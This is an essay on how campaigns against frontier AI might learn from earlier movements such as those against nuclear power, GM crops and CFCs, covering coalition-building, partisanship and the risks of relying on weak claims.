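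In the 1950s, insurers would not cover the full cost of a reactor accident. This might have prevented an American nuclear industry from developing if Congress had not limited the industry's liability in 1957. Insurers could still make businesses wary of using risky AI systems, but they have little influence over a developer that can train a model without insurance.

It is also hard to find an equivalent of the landowner for AI. AI companies often rent their computers from firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which could in principle refuse, as the space corporation did. But these firms have invested in the same AI companies or build their own models.

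States have more freedom to set limits than councils do. A state might rely on the Supreme Court's 1983 ruling on reactors to defend limits on data centres as a way to control electricity costs. But federal politicians most want to override state limits on the models themselves.

Employees may be the exception to the pattern. The researchers who can build a frontier model are few and hard to replace, and some are rich enough to leave. If enough of them came to think the work was wrong, they could hold back the field, as climate scientists once did with geoengineering. Nobody has yet organised a refusal among AI researchers on anything like that scale.

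### Joining people with other complaints

Campaigners who fear extinction disagree about whether to join people who object to AI for other reasons. Joining would add to their numbers, and the two sides often have the same opponents. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that his group welcomes people with any concern about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks the climate movement can contain so many different groups because they all want to slow and reverse warming. She thinks AI campaigners might find a shared goal if their groups met regularly.

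Leicht and Nguyen objected that such a movement would spread confusion. Some people who fear superintelligence have a related objection. They think only drastic policies would help much, such as strict limits on private ownership of AI chips or a pause negotiated with China, and that politicians won't support these until they understand the danger. A coalition built on electricity bills or copyright may win votes without explaining that danger, and may accept laws that don't address it. For example, Virginia's new payment rules protect electricity customers but don't restrict which AI models can be trained with the power.

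Distrust is another obstacle. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, has called worries about extinction "corporate-funded junk science". Harrison thought a pause would in theory help both sides, since it would delay biased systems as well as dangerous ones. But groups like the League had not asked for a pause, and he doubted that a squabbling coalition would achieve much. Stopping frontier AI also would not end police face recognition or autonomous weapons.

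Environmental groups have gone further in combining their complaints. Low studied eight of their reports and briefings and interviewed nine people, and found that "justice" linked digital rights, energy and climate. The groups argue that poor communities suffer both the pollution and the surveillance, while a few large companies gain power and sell AI to oil producers. More than 130 organisations signed a joint statement with 15 demands for the AI summit in Paris.

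This is an injustice frame with clear culprits, but the demands are mostly conditional. The groups want companies to disclose their energy use, build new renewable power to match it, and let homes and hospitals have electricity first. A company could meet most of these demands and still build superintelligence. None of the people Low interviewed wanted to reject AI altogether, and the Swedish branch of the World Wildlife Fund (WWF) had published a report on AI's environmental benefits.

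Low also found possible strains. Groups that campaign against fossil fuels have little to do with digital rights, and a humanitarian charity short of money may care more about using AI than about AI's emissions. Most interviewees were technology specialists who couldn't speak for their organisations, so the larger groups may yet take a different position. The interviewees wanted practical compromise rather than consensus, partly because they feared that companies would otherwise divide them.

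The earlier campaigns suggest that this is realistic. The 27 organisations behind San Francisco's face recognition ban agreed on one law, and the Sámi and Greenpeace agreed to oppose one experiment. For people who fear extinction, joining others on a single demand makes sense if meeting it would reduce the danger. Protecting employees who report safety problems and preserving the states' power to regulate AI development would probably both do so. Limiting data centres' water use would not, even if the demand attracted many supporters.

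### One party or both

The language of justice is familiar on the left, so AI could become a partisan issue. In AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* (2024), the researcher Heninger argues that American environmentalists had support from both parties in the 1980s and lost it through a series of bad choices. They allied closely with Al Gore and the Democrats without also seeking out rising Republicans. In 1993 their allies proposed an energy tax with exemptions for favoured industries, and in 1997 they backed the Kyoto climate treaty, whose terms the Senate had already rejected. Both efforts failed and gave opponents something to rally against.

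Heninger blames fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks more than he blames environmentalists, but activists can only change their own conduct. They also had time to do so, since he says only one conservative think tank regularly promoted doubts about climate change in 1995. He advises AI campaigners to find allies in both parties, avoid taking up their allies' unrelated causes, and work on local issues, where party loyalties are weaker. He also warns against relying too heavily on one movement's history.

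Opponents of data centres have more or less followed the advice about local issues, and politicians from both parties have joined them. His warning about losing legislative battles fits less well, at least in California, where Newsom vetoed Wiener's bill in 2024 and signed a milder one a year later.

Some campaigners want a movement with a much wider programme. *The Fight Against Big Tech's AI Takeover Must Continue Past the Midterms* (McCoy, 2026) describes opposition to AI as part of a popular struggle against "tech oligarchical power". McCoy connects data centres with police surveillance, military technology and the exploitation of workers, and wants the movement to offer a broader vision for society. A wider programme could give unions and left-wing groups a reason to stay after their local disputes end. But it is also what Heninger means by mission creep, and some of the churchgoers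 who listen to Joe Allen would probably leave.

Attaching the issue to one party helped campaigners in Germany, but it would probably be riskier in the United States. Germany's Greens turned opposition to nuclear power into law, and Green ministers helped to block GM crops. A movement without a party depends on someone in office taking up its issue. But the Greens could win seats with a small share of the vote and then bargain for the policy they cared about most. American campaigners would have to attach themselves to one of two large parties, which has many other priorities and will eventually lose power. Their gains could then disappear, as Biden's order on AI did.

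Campaigners who want a federal law before 2029 need Republican votes. But the recent elections may push the issue towards one party. Opposition to data centres seems to have helped Democrats, and the AI committees that opposed the industry's money mostly targeted Republicans. De Simone, who has worked in environmental policy, told Transformer that a split like the one over climate change must be avoided "at all costs".

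### Learning from campaigns with weak claims

Some readers objected to Harrison's use of the campaigns against GM crops and nuclear power as models because they thought those campaigns had been wrong. One called Europe's restrictions on GM crops a mistake and said that nearly all experts in plant biology agreed. Harrison accepted that Europe had over-regulated the crops and that there was a scientific consensus that they were safe, but he thought the concerns about AI were better founded. Another reader, who broadly supported GM crops, nuclear power and geoengineering, said that campaigners could learn strategy from people whose goals were misguided.

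That reply is right about some tactics. A campaign can, without saying anything false, look for a supermarket or a county government with the power to refuse a technology. Other tactics are harder to separate from the claims that came with them. The word "Frankenfoods" worked by suggesting a horror that nobody had to demonstrate, and the rumour that Indian cotton contained Terminator genes helped activists because people believed it. If a method works equally well for real and imaginary dangers, its success is no evidence that the danger is real.

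Weak claims can also lead to the wrong policy. The reader who compared AI to railways worried that politicians would respond to whatever the public feared, perhaps by restricting useful tools, and not address the main danger. He also expected companies to expose false claims and appear to have science on their side. AI Impacts similarly advises campaigners to separate facts from policy preferences and state their uncertainty openly, because getting caught in a lie loses more trust than an awkward but honest message.

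AI campaigners may find this easier than opponents of GM crops did, because many AI researchers share their concern. Harrison compared these researchers to the Manhattan Project scientists who founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* to warn about the weapons they had helped to build. The campaign against CFCs is another useful model because it used a boycott and eventually gained a corporate ally. The evidence that CFCs damaged the ozone layer also grew stronger during the campaign.
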